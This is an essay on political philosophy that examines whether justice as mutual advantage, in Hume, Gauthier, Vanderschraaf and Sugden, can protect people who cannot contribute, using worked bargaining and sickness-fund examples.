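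Suppose that women in a country where men own everything band together and win the right to property. Their alliance either created a claim of justice or forced men to respect one that women already had. Hume's phrase "severe tyranny" suggests that men were wronging women all along, but he could call a cruel government a tyranny without calling it unjust in his narrow sense. His general argument, that rules of justice don't bind where they are useless, is compatible with both answers. If "useful" means useful to the men, the claim begins when excluding women starts to harm men more than it benefits them, whereas women already had the claim if it means useful to a public that includes them.

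Hume tells a story about such a combination in another essay, *Of Love and Marriage*, which Limongi discusses. The women of Scythia find all the men drunk, chain them and put out their eyes, so that the men will be humble and dependent. Hume calls this barbarous, but he puts much of the blame on men, saying that women would never think authority worth disputing if men did not abuse it. He therefore thought that the stronger sex could be at fault before the weaker one retaliated, though the fault might again be inhumanity and not injustice. The women's combination reversed the domination rather than leading to justice, because the blinded men could no longer resist.

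It matters whether the weak have a claim of justice or only one of humanity, because humanity gives them no right to refuse. Ridge (2011), in *Hume, The Circumstances of Justice, and Paternalism*, argues that Hume's best reply to the standard objections commits him to an odious form of paternalism. In Ridge's example, as Zagorac describes it, the crew of an advanced spaceship meets rational beings whose planet faces an ecological disaster. The inhabitants know this, and know that they would live just as well on another planet, but they refuse to leave. The crew moves them by force for their own good.

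Nobody would object to moving a horse out of a burning stable against its will. But a government that moved a Native American nation to safer land against its will, out of sincere concern for its welfare, would be doing the same thing as Ridge's crew. The nation would have grounds for complaint if it had a right to its land, but not if it were owed only humane treatment.

Zagorac concludes that humanity protects the weak too little. People can feel for anyone but mostly help those close to them, which left Native Americans exposed. They also most often threaten those close to them, which is a danger for wives. She adds that "gentle usage" means treating the weak considerately but does nothing to remove the inequality that puts them at the mercy of the strong.

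## How does Gauthier reach the same exclusion from rational choice?

Hume thought that people naturally feel for one another, so even creatures outside justice could expect gentle treatment. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier instead asks which rules people would accept and then keep if each tried to satisfy his own preferences as fully as possible and none cared about the others. The result is a recognisable morality of honesty and fair dealing, but it covers only those from whom one can expect to gain.

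Svejda (2010) explains in *Irrelevance and Evaluation* that Gauthier treats a perfectly competitive market as a "morally free zone", because people who pursue their own interests there also benefit everyone else. Gauthier thinks moral constraint is necessary only where this harmony fails. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither cheated than if both did.

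### Dividing the surplus

Suppose A makes 80 working alone, B makes 20, and together they make 140. Their baseline total is 100, so the cooperative surplus is 40. Neither will accept less than he could make alone, so the most A can claim is 120, which leaves B with 20, and the most B can claim is 60. These claims add up to 180, so at least one of them has to accept less than he claims.

Gauthier measures A's *relative concession* by dividing what A gives up (his claim minus what he gets) by what A stood to gain (his claim minus his baseline). Gauthier argues that rational bargainers would choose the agreement in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible, a rule he calls *minimax relative concession*. If A gets 100 and B gets 40, each gives up 20 of a possible 40, so each concedes one half. If A insisted on 110, he would concede a quarter and B would concede three quarters.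 No division brings the largest concession below one half, so they settle on 100 and 40.

A still ends up with two and a half times as much as B. His greater productivity raises his baseline but not his share of the surplus. The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule, which maximises the product of the two gains and also gives 100 and 40 here. The exclusion follows under either rule, because both need a surplus to divide.

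If A and B together make only 100, there is no surplus. Each can do as well alone, so they have nothing to agree on. The same is true if B can make nothing and adds nothing to A's 80. Gauthier's rule gives even a weak party half of the surplus it helps create, but it gives nothing to a party who adds nothing.

### Masters, slaves and the proviso

A could try to improve his baseline by force. Suppose he compels B to work with him, and they still produce 140. He spends 15 on guards and 10 on keeping B alive, so he ends with 115 and B with 10. The guards produce nothing, so both men could gain by getting rid of them and splitting the 15 equally, which would leave A with 122.5 and B with 17.5.

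Gauthier tells a story about masters and slaves who make a bargain like this. The masters give up their costly coercion, and the slaves promise to keep serving voluntarily. Once free, the former slaves stop serving, and Gauthier thinks this is rational. In the example, B accepted 17.5 only because the guards had left him with 10. After the guards have gone, he can make 20 alone, so he loses 2.5 by keeping his promise.

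Gauthier concludes that people will willingly keep an agreement only if nobody entered the bargaining with gains from coercion. He adapts a *proviso* from John Locke, which forbids people to better their own situation by worsening someone else's. A has worsened B's situation if B would have fared better in A's absence. B would have had 20 without A, so the proviso restores the baseline of 80 for A and 20 for B, and with it the agreement of 100 and 40.

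The proviso forbids some harms but not neglect. Gauthier imagines sixteen Robinson Crusoes on separate islands. Some are strong, clever and energetic, while others are weak, stupid or lazy, and some islands are much richer than others. None of them has made another worse off, so the proviso doesn't require those who have plenty to share with the starving.

### Keeping the agreement

Even a fair agreement leaves each party tempted to cheat. Hume's farmers kept their promises because they wanted help at later harvests. Gauthier wants a reason to keep an agreement that holds when two people will never meet again, so he asks which disposition it would be rational to have.

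A *straightforward maximizer* cheats whenever he would gain by it. A *constrained maximizer* keeps fair and beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating, but she doesn't let known cheats exploit her. If nobody could tell the two apart, the cheat would always do better. But Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can partly read their dispositions, so a cheat often finds that nobody will cooperate with him.

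Whether constraint benefits a person depends on how well people can tell cooperators from cheats. Suppose half the population is constrained, and a person gets 1 by cheating someone who cooperates, 2/3 when both cooperate, 1/3 when neither does, and 0 when she cooperates and the other person cheats. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained people recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a constrained person mistakes a cheat for a cooperator and gets exploited.

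Everyone can count on 1/3, so one only needs to compare what each disposition adds to that:

- The constrained person meets another constrained person half the time and gains 1/3 if they recognise each other, which adds *p*/6.
- She meets a cheat the other half of the time and loses 1/3 if he exploits her, which subtracts *q*/6.
- The straightforward maximizer meets a constrained person half the time and gains 2/3 if he exploits her, which adds *q*/3.

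Constraint is advantageous if *p*/6 − *q*/6 is greater than *q*/3, which means that the chance of mutual recognition (*p*) must be more than three times the chance of exploitation (*q*).

Now write C for the payoff when both cooperate, N for the payoff when neither does, and *r* for the share of the population that is constrained. Gauthier's general condition, as *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) quotes it, is

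*p*/*q* > (1 − N)/(C − N) + (1 − *r*)N/[*r*(C − N)].

The first term reflects the temptation to exploit constrained people, and the second reflects the danger of being exploited. The second term grows quickly as constrained people become rarer. With the original payoffs, the required ratio is 2 if everyone is constrained, 3 if half are, and 11 if one in ten is.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning works only for a single agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The condition treats *r* as fixed, but if everyone chooses a disposition at once, *r* depends on what they all choose. Other critics doubt that the argument works even for one agent. Being the kind of person who keeps agreements may benefit her, but that doesn't make it rational to keep a particular agreement when cheating would benefit her more. These are serious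 objections to Gauthier's account of why people should be moral, but they don't help the powerless, because his theory protects fewer people if constraint is harder to justify than he thought.

### Why power weakens the reason for constraint

Someone with enough power can do well without anyone's cooperation. If N rises from 1/3 to 1/2 and everything else stays the same, cooperation adds only 1/6 to what a person would have anyway, and someone who is exploited loses 1/2 instead of 1/3. The required ratio then rises from 3 to 6.

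When half the population is constrained, Gauthier's condition simplifies to *p*/*q* > 1/(C − N), where C − N is the gain from cooperation. The required ratio therefore rises without limit as that gain approaches zero.

| Payoff without cooperation (N) | Gain from cooperation (C − N) | Required ratio of *p* to *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | More than 3 |
| 1/2 | 1/6 | More than 6 |
| 3/5 | 1/15 | More than 15 |
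| 2/3 | 0 | No ratio is enough |

The condition uses the payoffs of the person choosing a disposition, so it can hold for one person and not for another in the same society. If the actual ratio is 4, someone who would have 1/3 without cooperation has reason to be constrained, and someone who would have 1/2 does not. Gauthier's bargain offsets this a little, because a stronger party also gets better terms. If A could make 100 alone instead of 80, he would get 110 from the agreement instead of 100, but his gain from cooperating would still fall from 20 to 10.

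Skill at deception has a similar effect. In the condition, *q* is both the chance that cheats exploit a constrained person and the chance that a cheat succeeds. These could differ for someone who reads others well but is hard to read. Suppose she never falls for a cheat, and constrained people always recognise her when she is constrained herself. With the original payoffs, she does better as a cheat if she can fool more than half of the constrained people she meets. If her N is 1/2, fooling more than a third is enough. This extension follows from Gauthier's reasoning, though it is not his own, because he relies on translucency to make honesty advantageous and people differ in how translucent they are.

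### Beyond the pale

Gauthier states openly on page 268 that animals, the unborn and those he calls the congenitally handicapped fall "beyond the pale" of a morality that depends on mutual benefit. Earlier in the book he remarks that humans benefit from their dealings with horses but do not cooperate with them. He also writes in a footnote that it is a euphemism to speak of helping handicapped people lead productive lives when the services they need exceed anything they could produce, and that such talk hides an issue nobody wants to face.

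The obstacle to including these beings is that a rational adult who didn't care about an infant, for example, would want to know what he would get in return, even if someone bargained skilfully on the infant's behalf. Eggers, in *A challenge to contractarianism*, calls it a misunderstanding to think that they are left out because they can't sign a contract, since the agreement is purely hypothetical. One could ask what an infant would accept if it could bargain, just as one asks this about adults.

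Gauthier gives future people more protection than the word "unborn" suggests. Generations overlap, so people always deal with others older and younger than themselves. Those who are young now will later cooperate with people who do not yet exist, and he thinks this chain of cooperation gives the living a reason not to use everything up. But it protects future people only through those who will one day deal with them, so it gives people living now no reason to avoid a harm that will appear only after everyone they could ever cooperate with has died.

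Gauthier expected readers to find the exclusion repugnant, and he advised them to trust theory over intuition. If morality is to be part of rational choice, he asked, what weight can an objection based only on moral intuitions have? This is a fair reply to anyone who accepts his starting point, because he wanted to justify morality to people who don't already share its attitudes, and he could hardly do that by appealing to those attitudes.

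Gauthier's argument may show that even someone who cares about nobody else has reason to keep certain rules, but it doesn't follow that nobody has a moral duty beyond those rules. To justify the exclusion, he also needs to claim that only mutual benefit can justify a moral duty. Svejda reports that Gauthier sees a foundational crisis in morality and regards contractarianism as its only plausible resolution. Svejda disagrees and defends the view that morality itself provides good reasons for action. If that is right, a person's suffering could be a reason to help him whether or not he can offer anything in return.

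### Does the proviso protect the powerless?

The proviso seems to protect them, since it forbids people to gain by harming others. Take the case in which A and B make only 100 together. Suppose A can seize 15 of B's 20 by using up 5 of his own. He would then have 90 instead of 80, and B would have 5. The proviso forbids this because A would better himself by worsening B's situation.

Gauthier, however, argues that rational people accept the proviso so that others will cooperate with them willingly. It binds only those who expect to gain from cooperating. A expects no such gain from B and loses nothing if B refuses to work with him afterwards, so he has no reason to observe the proviso.

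Gauthier illustrates this with families who fish along a river. The families upstream dump waste that kills fish downstream. They would do the same if nobody lived downstream, so in his view they are not gaining at the expense of the families who do. Dumping the waste violates the proviso only once the two groups start to trade or cooperate. Until then, the families downstream can lose their livelihood and have no complaint under the proviso.

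A surplus does not guarantee B's safety either. A gets 100 from fair cooperation, but he gets 115 if he forces B to work and spends 15 on guards and 10 on B's upkeep. A gains more by force whenever the guards and upkeep together cost less than 40, B's share under a fair agreement. If the guards cost 35 instead, A would be left with 95 and would do better to free B and bargain with him.

Gauthier accepts this implication. He says that only beings whose abilities are roughly equal, or complement one another, can expect cooperation to benefit them all. Between unequals, one party may benefit most by coercing the other, and his theory would give that party no reason to refrain. People can still condemn the coercion, but he thinks they can appeal to a rationally grounded morality only where both sides stand to benefit. Svejda illustrates the proviso with someone who is offered only slavery or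 abject poverty at the bargaining table and would be better off not cooperating at all with the people offering those terms. This example assumes that he can walk away, which the slaves in Gauthier's story could not do until the masters removed the guards.

The story therefore ends happily only if the cost of coercion is high. Gauthier also applies his theory to peoples at different levels of development, where this cost can depend on technology. Better weapons might let one people control another at a cost of 15 instead of 35. The weaker people would be as productive and willing to cooperate as before, but the stronger people would no longer have a reason to deal fairly with them. If the weaker people acquired the same weapons, the stronger people would have that reason again. Hume left it unclear what mistake Europeans had made about Native Americans. On Gauthier's theory, they made a mistake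 only if they could have gained more from fair dealing than from conquest.

### The revisions of 2013

Gauthier changed his account of rationality in an article marking the book's twenty-fifth anniversary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he stopped treating the problem as a bargain between maximizers and described the parties as *Pareto-optimizers*. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Rational cooperators want such an outcome so that no possible benefits go unused. The change gives them no new concern for one another.

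Gauthier also replaced minimax relative concession with *maximin proportionate gain*. For each party, one divides his actual gain from cooperation by the largest gain he could have made. One then chooses the outcome in which the smallest of these fractions is as large as possible. A and B could each gain at most 40. If A gets 100 and B gets 40, each gains 20, so both fractions are one half, and the new principle gives the same division as the old one.

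The revised theory also fails in the same case. When A and B together make only 100, neither can gain anything, so there is no fraction of the largest possible gain to compare. The preference for Pareto-optimal outcomes doesn't solve this. Slavery with guards is wasteful, so it isn't Pareto-optimal, but an arrangement in which B serves obediently for 11 and A keeps 129 is, because nobody could improve B's position without making A's worse. It avoids such an outcome only if the parties start from a fair baseline and divide the gains proportionately, and A has a reason to do that only if he wants B's willing cooperation.

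### Can others confer moral standing?

On Gauthier's theory, what someone is owed depends on how useful he is to others and how hard he is to coerce. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes an impartiality objection to this, which holds that every human being is owed certain duties whatever his powers or abilities. It adds that even if the proviso removed every past inequality due to domination, differences in natural talent could make domination possible again.

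The objection applies to able people as well as the severely disabled, since an able person can also stop being useful, as the farmer's neighbour did once the farmer hired reapers. Suppose A learns B's trade and can make 120 alone. B still makes 20 alone, and together they still make 140, so cooperation no longer produces a surplus and, on Gauthier's account, A no longer owes B fair dealing.

Some contractarians reply that the powerless can have *moral standing*, meaning that others owe duties to them rather than merely having duties that concern them. Christopher Morris developed this idea in a series of papers from 1991 onwards. On his account, people who gain from constraining one another have primary standing, and they can confer secondary standing on others they care about. Parents, for example, might insist that any agreement they join protect their children.

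Andrew Cohen describes how this could work for animals, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia* gives an example based on his proposal. Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she accepts that she has duties to his dog, Rosko. If Jane later hurts Rosko, she wrongs both Bob and the dog. In *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (2016), Cohen claims that contractarianism is more inclusive than its critics and Gauthier himself sometimes suggest. He argues that it can justify equal standing for human persons in some respects, and enough standing for many animals to require decent treatment. Some beings may have more standing than others, but he denies that this necessarily licenses oppression.

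This reply shows that beings who can't bargain can still get something, but how much depends on what their friends' cooperation is worth to others. In the earlier case, A could raise his income from 80 to 90 by robbing B. Suppose C is fond of B, and A could make 100 by cooperating with C. If C refuses to cooperate unless A leaves B alone, A does better to agree. But if robbing B would bring A's income to 110, he would rob B and do without C.

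C's affection also weakens C in the bargain. If A knows that C cares about B, A can demand a larger share in return for leaving B alone. Gauthier kept concern for others out of the bargain, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia* cites Susan Dimock's argument that including it could let people be exploited through that concern. She thinks women are especially at risk, because most cultures train them to put other people's welfare first. Secondary standing depends on the attachments that Gauthier excluded, so a contractarian who relies on it has to accept this danger or find another way to prevent it.

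The encyclopedia also reports Julia Tanner's objection that this kind of standing depends on what the contractors happen to care about. They may protect dogs and ignore rats, or protect animals only until it becomes inconvenient. Morris and Cohen could answer that almost any protection depends on what people with power are willing to support. Protections do need that support to work in practice, but the impartiality objection concerns what the powerless are owed, and they can be owed protection that nobody is willing to give.

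It is also unclear whether Jane owes her duty to Rosko. Suppose Bob loses interest in the dog and tells Jane she may do what she likes with him. If this ends her duty, Bob controlled it all along, and it looks more like a duty to Bob concerning his dog. If the duty survives Bob's change of mind, Rosko's standing is more secure, but mutual advantage no longer explains why Jane should respect it. The contractarian could say that Bob and Jane agreed to make the duty permanent. Jane would then have a reason to keep it as long as she wanted to deal with people who cared whether she kept such agreements.

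## Can mutual advantage cover people who contribute nothing?

Gauthier accepted that his theory excludes people who have nothing to offer. Critics such as Martha Nussbaum reject the whole approach for this reason. Their *Vulnerability Objection* is that justice as mutual advantage is not a proper account of justice because it denies its benefits to the vulnerable, those who cannot add to the cooperative surplus by their own efforts. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, replies that the objection depends on the *Contribution Requirement*, the rule that only those who contribute to the cooperative surplus may share in it, and that the theory can do without this rule.

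Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* ("Justice as mutual benefit"), explains why the requirement seems natural. Five people, each bad at some part of gardening, grow far more tomatoes together than they could separately. An outsider who did none of the work can ask for some tomatoes, but he can hardly call it unjust if they refuse. Eriksson adds that this judgement is weaker if the outsider wanted to help and couldn't, and weaker still if he has no other way to survive.

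The rest of Vanderschraaf's theory doesn't settle whether people who contribute nothing get a share. Eriksson (2022) explains in *Sharing with the vulnerable?* that, under Vanderschraaf's theory, each person expects others to restrain themselves towards her if she follows the rules, and to stop restraining themselves if she breaks them. But a newborn can neither follow nor break a rule that people should help with the harvest. The Contribution Requirement would exclude her, so Vanderschraaf drops it and asks for contributions only from those who can make them.

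### The Provider-Recipient game

Vanderschraaf supports this with a game he presented in 2011 and again in *Strategic Justice* (2019). Members of a community meet repeatedly in pairs, with no fixed last round, and chance decides their roles. A *provider* produces a good and decides how much of it to offer his partner. An *active recipient* can accept the offer or refuse it, and refusing destroys the good for both of them. An *inactive recipient* can do nothing, so she gets only what the provider chooses to give her.

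Unlike active recipients, inactive ones cannot make their resentment felt, so they are as powerless as Hume's weak creatures. Most members, however, are inactive only some of the time.

Vanderschraaf protects inactive recipients by having other members punish anyone who cheats them. A member stays *innocent* until he offers an innocent partner less than half, which makes him *guilty*. Providers give half to the innocent and nothing to the guilty. Active recipients accept any offer from an innocent provider and refuse any offer from a guilty one, however generous. A provider who keeps everything from a sick partner therefore gains once, but later partners destroy what he produces and give him nothing when he is in need. Someone who can never be a provider can never offer anyone too little, so she stays innocent and always gets her half.

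Ordinary members gain from this rule because they are sometimes inactive themselves. With a good like food, the first meal matters more than the second, so half of the good might be worth about 0.71 as much as the whole. A provider who shares then gives up 0.29, and his partner gains 0.71. Members who are inactive often enough gain more in those rounds than they lose as providers.

Vanderschraaf also considers an unlucky member whose partner is inactive every time he is the provider. According to Eriksson, this member still does better if providers share equally with everyone than if they share only with active recipients, provided he is inactive himself more than 0.2929 of the time. This figure follows if half of the good is worth 1/√2 (about 0.7071) of the whole and he is the provider whenever he isn't inactive. If he is inactive for a fraction *m* of the time, he gains 0.7071*m* from sharing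 and loses 0.2929(1 − *m*). The gain is larger once *m* exceeds 0.2929.

This threshold applies to a contributor who often needs help himself. Eriksson considers the crucial case to be someone who is inactive all the time, and the threshold doesn't establish whether contributors would gain by sharing with her. A provider loses 0.29 whenever he shares with such a partner, and she will never produce anything to share with him. He would do better under a rule that covered his own inactive periods and excluded her.

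Members could adopt that rule by changing what makes someone guilty. Suppose they punished a provider only for giving too little to people who would themselves provide at some point. They would then support one another through illness but give nothing to the permanently inactive, and nobody would gain by being the only one to break the rule. They could even punish anyone who shared with the permanently inactive. As Eriksson notes, self-interested people can sustain almost any behaviour if they punish departures from it in the right way.

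### A sickness fund with ten members

Sugden's *Mutual Aid Game* is simpler and makes the costs easier to compare. He based it on a practice in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workers took up a collection for a sick or injured colleague. In each period of the game, one randomly chosen worker is sick, and the others decide whether to contribute. A worker who refuses to help someone in good standing loses his own good standing, and gets no help until he makes a contribution that the rule requires. To represent Vanderschraaf's proposal, Sugden adds members who can fall sick but can never contribute, and treats them as always in good standing.

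Suppose the fund has ten members, two of whom cannot contribute. Each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the sick person. (These numbers are not Sugden's.)

- A contributor is sick one period in ten, when seven others give him help worth 21. This is worth 2.1 a period on average.
- If the fund helps everyone, he pays 1 in the other nine periods out of ten, or 0.9 on average. His net gain is 1.2 a period.
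- If the fund helps only contributors, he pays in seven periods out of ten, and his net gain is 1.4.
- If there is no fund, he gains 0.

| Members who cannot contribute | Contributor's net gain if the fund helps everyone | Contributor's net gain if it helps only contributors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 8 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

With two members who can't contribute, the inclusive fund leaves each contributor 0.2 a period worse off than the exclusive one, or 1.6 in total. It gives each of those two members 2.4, or 4.8 in total. If eight members can't contribute, the inclusive fund still produces a net benefit, but the two contributors would be better off without it. Under justice as mutual advantage, one person's gain can't make up for another's loss, so the theory gives the contributors no reason to keep the fund going.

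Both kinds of fund can be stable. A contributor who stops paying saves 1 immediately but loses his net gain in every later period. With two members who can't contribute, continuing to pay into the inclusive fund is worthwhile if he weights the next period at least 0.45 times as much as the present one. For the exclusive fund, the threshold is 0.42. People who count the next period half as much as this one would therefore have reason to keep either rule.

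Few people are unable to contribute anything, so Eriksson counts people as vulnerable if they contribute less than they need to take out. In the fund, someone who could give only half a normal contribution would still be worth including on full terms, because her help would be worth 1.5 to a sick contributor, and he would give only 1 when she was sick. The others would lose by including her only if she could give less than a third of a normal contribution.

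A weaker person can therefore be a valuable partner, as Hume's theory also allows. Andreou (2017) argues in *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice* that rules of restraint can be mutually advantageous without rough equality of power. But someone who can contribute only a tenth as much as the others is in a much weaker position. They could still gain by offering her a little help in return, but benefits in proportion to her contribution might not keep her alive.

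### Why would contributors choose the inclusive fund?

Vanderschraaf shows that the inclusive arrangement can be stable and can leave contributors better off than no arrangement. In the fund, they get 1.2 rather than 0. Eriksson asks why self-interested contributors would settle for 1.2 when they could have 1.4. They would also have to agree to punish anyone who didn't help the two non-contributors, although every contributor would be better off without that rule.

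Eriksson still credits Vanderschraaf with showing that self-interested people can gain from equal sharing even when some contribute much more than others, whereas earlier theories often assumed that everyone contributes about equally. But Vanderschraaf claims only that such people *can* agree to share with everyone, not that they will. If whatever they agree to is just, the exclusive fund is just too, because it is stable and benefits everyone in it.

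Eriksson also accuses Vanderschraaf of inconsistency. Vanderschraaf says that Gauthier's theory is no longer purely one of mutual advantage because its baseline already includes property rights. Eriksson replies that his own rule, that people must contribute only if they can, is also a moral assumption that self-interest doesn't support. Vanderschraaf could answer that he has removed an assumption rather than added one, since without the Contribution Requirement the theory allows both kinds of fund. That is a fair answer if he wants to show only that inclusion is permissible. If he wants to say that the exclusive fund is unjust, he needs a further reason, because the contributors' advantage favors that fund.

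Contributors would have a selfish reason to choose the inclusive fund if they couldn't tell which members would never contribute. They would have to help everyone or nobody, and 1.2 is better than 0. A contributor might also be wrongly classed as unable to contribute and get nothing from the exclusive fund. He would prefer the inclusive one if he thought the chance of this was more than one in seven. Checking who qualifies also costs money, and if it cost each contributor more than 0.2 a period, they would do better with the inclusive fund.

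Eriksson doubts that these considerations help the people most in need. Severe lifelong disabilities are often easy to recognise. Many benefits are also meant specifically for disabled people, so a government could abolish them without checking anyone else's eligibility. Uncertainty best protects people whose prospects are hard to judge, and better diagnosis would reduce that protection.

Even if contributors had no right to exclude anyone, they could leave. The eight contributors in the example could set up their own fund and get 1.4 each. Eriksson points out that tomato growers can start again elsewhere, whereas a state includes all its citizens. But productive citizens could still change the rules so that people received benefits in proportion to their contributions.

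### Is the inclusive fund mutually advantageous?

Sugden thinks the relationship between contributors and non-contributors is self-evidently not mutually advantageous. He imagines mutual aid starting with tacit agreements between pairs of people, like Hume's two farmers, and then spreading. Nobody looking after his own interests would make such an agreement with someone who could never help him.

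Yet Sugden also says that the inclusive rule is a Humean convention as long as the proportion of non-contributors isn't too large. Everyone prefers it to having no fund, as his definition requires. Both claims can be true because contributors gain from the fund as a whole but lose from having the two non-contributors in it.

The comparison with having no rules excludes very little, as with the villagers' tribute to the raiders. A productive enough society could support aristocrats who can work but refuse to, and still leave everyone better off than they would be without rules. The Contribution Requirement excludes these aristocrats, but it also excludes people who cannot work. Vanderschraaf's alternative, that everyone must contribute if able, separates the two groups in the way most people would want. But a self-interested contributor has no reason to care which group someone belongs to,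 since he gives up just as much to support either.

Without the Contribution Requirement, the theory also has no obvious limit on whom it could cover. Vanderschraaf argues that members of a mutually advantageous society might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures. He concludes that the theory's real danger is that it includes too much. In *Strategic Justice*, he adds that a community would probably limit membership to human beings because that boundary is salient, meaning it stands out and people can easily coordinate on it.

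Salience may well explain where people draw the boundary, but it doesn't show that they have drawn it in the right place. The difference Europeans saw between themselves and Native Americans was also salient, and it helped them treat Native Americans as outside the rules.

### How a rule can spread beyond those who gain from it

Sugden doesn't think contributors would leave the vulnerable without help. He cites Hume's observation that a general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". Members of a sickness fund might begin with the rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute. It is a small mental step from there to the rule that everyone who isn't sick should contribute if they can. People could also include the vulnerable out of humanity, because it would be cruel to refuse such important help to people who, through no fault of their own, couldn't meet the entry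 requirements.

Once people follow the inclusive rule, it can come to feel like an obligation. Sugden thinks people naturally resent someone who deliberately harms them by doing something they had good reason not to expect, and that bystanders who keep the rule sympathise. A disabled member who has always received help from the fund would resent a neighbour who refused to contribute, and the others would take her side. If the community had never helped people like her, she would not expect him to contribute, so his refusal would not provoke this resentment. A newborn has no expectations in either community, so the other members would have to feel the resentment on her behalf.

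Eriksson suggests a similar evolutionary explanation. Over the long run, humans may have gained more from a general tendency to share than from keeping track of who could never repay them. She thinks this approach is promising for Vanderschraaf, who describes his project as mainly explanatory. If the aim is to explain why people feel they should share with the vulnerable, it doesn't matter that some recipients receive more than they contribute.

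But an explanation of this kind doesn't give contributors a reason to keep the inclusive rule once someone points out that the exclusive one would save them money. If two of the ten members can't contribute, each contributor would save 0.2 a period, and people may not think about it. If six can't, each would save 0.6, and the inclusive fund gives contributors nothing. Habit and sympathy would then have to sustain the rule at a higher cost to each contributor, while more people depended on it.

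Sugden asks what more anyone could want once everyone follows the inclusive rule and feels obliged to. As a follower of Hume, he isn't sure what it would mean to add that the rule is one of justice, or why that would matter. Eriksson replies that calling the rule one of justice makes a practical difference, because people regard injustice in a society as more serious than a lack of generosity, and because someone who can demand a share is in a stronger position than someone who must appeal to other people's goodwill.

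### Impossible, not guaranteed or improbable?

Some of the disagreement arises because critics can mean different things by the objection. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, distinguishes the claims that mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it does not guarantee their protection, and that it is unlikely to protect them.

Vanderschraaf's game is a counterexample to the claim that protecting the vulnerable is impossible under mutual advantage. Van Schoelandt concedes that mutual advantage cannot guarantee protection, so its defenders must argue that a guarantee is too much to demand from a conception of justice. He leaves the claim that protection is improbable to further research, which would need to establish when people tend to include the vulnerable and which social conditions make people able or unable to cooperate.

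Von Platz (2022), in *The silver bullet*, thinks Vanderschraaf's example doesn't answer the objection. The example shows that justice as mutual advantage can extend concern to the vulnerable in some situations, but the objection is that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations. The sickness fund supports his view. When two members can't contribute, the inclusive fund is at least better for the contributors than no fund. If an accident at work then disabled six more, it would be worse for them than no fund. The original two would lose whatever claim they had because others had become disabled, even though their own needs hadn't changed.

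Defenders could reply that no theory can guarantee that people will do what justice requires, but that reply doesn't settle what the vulnerable are owed. Van Schoelandt follows Vanderschraaf in asking whether the vulnerable will receive the benefits of justice, and sets aside whether they are owed those benefits. He acknowledges that some critics would still object if the vulnerable received everything they needed only by accident or because of a duty to somebody else.

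Whether protection is improbable depends on what one assumes about contributors' motives. Eriksson takes Vanderschraaf's agents to be purely self-interested, but Van Schoelandt quotes Vanderschraaf as saying that his account does not presuppose "only egoistic preferences". In the fund, a contributor who cared about everyone else's gains and losses a tenth as much as his own would prefer to include the two non-contributors, who would gain 4.8 in total while he would lose only 0.2. Many real societies do support people with lifelong disabilities, and a little concern for others may be enough to explain why. But Gauthier deliberately kept this concern, which Hume calls humanity, out of his argument.

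### Insurance against one's own weakness

Contributors have a selfish reason to protect people whose condition they might one day share. Citing the philosopher Lawrence Becker, Eriksson allows that self-interested people might set up social insurance for those who become severely disabled later in life. Since the fund triples the value of each contribution, a worker could gain from such insurance even if his risk were half everyone else's.

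The same reasoning covers everyone who is helpless for a while. Van Schoelandt notes that hardly any society has thought people lose their claims to justice every night when they fall asleep. The reasoning can also cover old people with dementia who paid for their care in advance. He points out that one benefit of justice is that contracts are kept, so insurance companies must pay out. An old man with dementia may be unable to complain if his insurer keeps the money, but younger customers who heard about it would have good reason to stop paying.

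Insurance leaves out people who were disabled from birth, because no working adult runs the risk of having been born unable to work. An insurance fund could support a man who was paralysed at twenty and refuse a woman with the same needs who was paralysed from birth. It would also leave out more people as contributors learned more about their own risks. If a genetic test showed that some workers would never get a certain disease, those workers would have no selfish reason to keep insuring people who might.

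People could insure themselves against having a severely disabled child. This would cover some people disabled from birth, but only those whose parents had taken out insurance in time. And a prospective parent who took it out would be acting for the sake of a child they expected to love.

### Protection through love

Christopher Morris's idea of secondary standing, under which contributors can confer moral standing on those they care about, relies on love in the same way. Vanderschraaf objects that this makes justice partial. Eriksson agrees, and adds that it would cover only some of the vulnerable. Most parents love their disabled children, but the children may outlive their parents, and not all of them find a friend or partner to take the parents' place.

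Even a devoted parent may not be able to persuade the others to cover his child. Suppose one of the eight contributors in an exclusive fund threatens to leave unless the fund covers his daughter, who cannot contribute. His membership is worth 0.2 a period to each of the others, and covering her would cost each of them 0.1, so they would be better off covering her than losing him. But if he left, he would lose 1.4 a period and his daughter would still have no cover. The others might therefore expect him to stay even if they refused. He would have a better chance if several parents could leave together and start their own fund.

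Another suggestion is that the love and care vulnerable people give others count as a contribution. Eriksson points out that other contributors don't receive that love, so they have no reason to give anything in return. People with severe disabilities also vary as much as anyone in how affectionate they are, and some have selfish or cruel relatives who would be hard for anyone to love.

She also worries about what this would do to relationships. If a woman could get food only by making her brother feel loved, she would risk losing it by being in a bad mood or asking to be left alone, while he could mistreat her without risking his own share.

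### Finding another contribution

Some people who can't contribute could do so if others arranged things differently. A wheelchair user who can't do a job in a building with stairs may be able to do it in one with ramps. Equipment, training and rehabilitation can also turn people who need support into people who provide it. Eriksson replies that a theory of mutual advantage supports paying for these changes only if they benefit those who already contribute.

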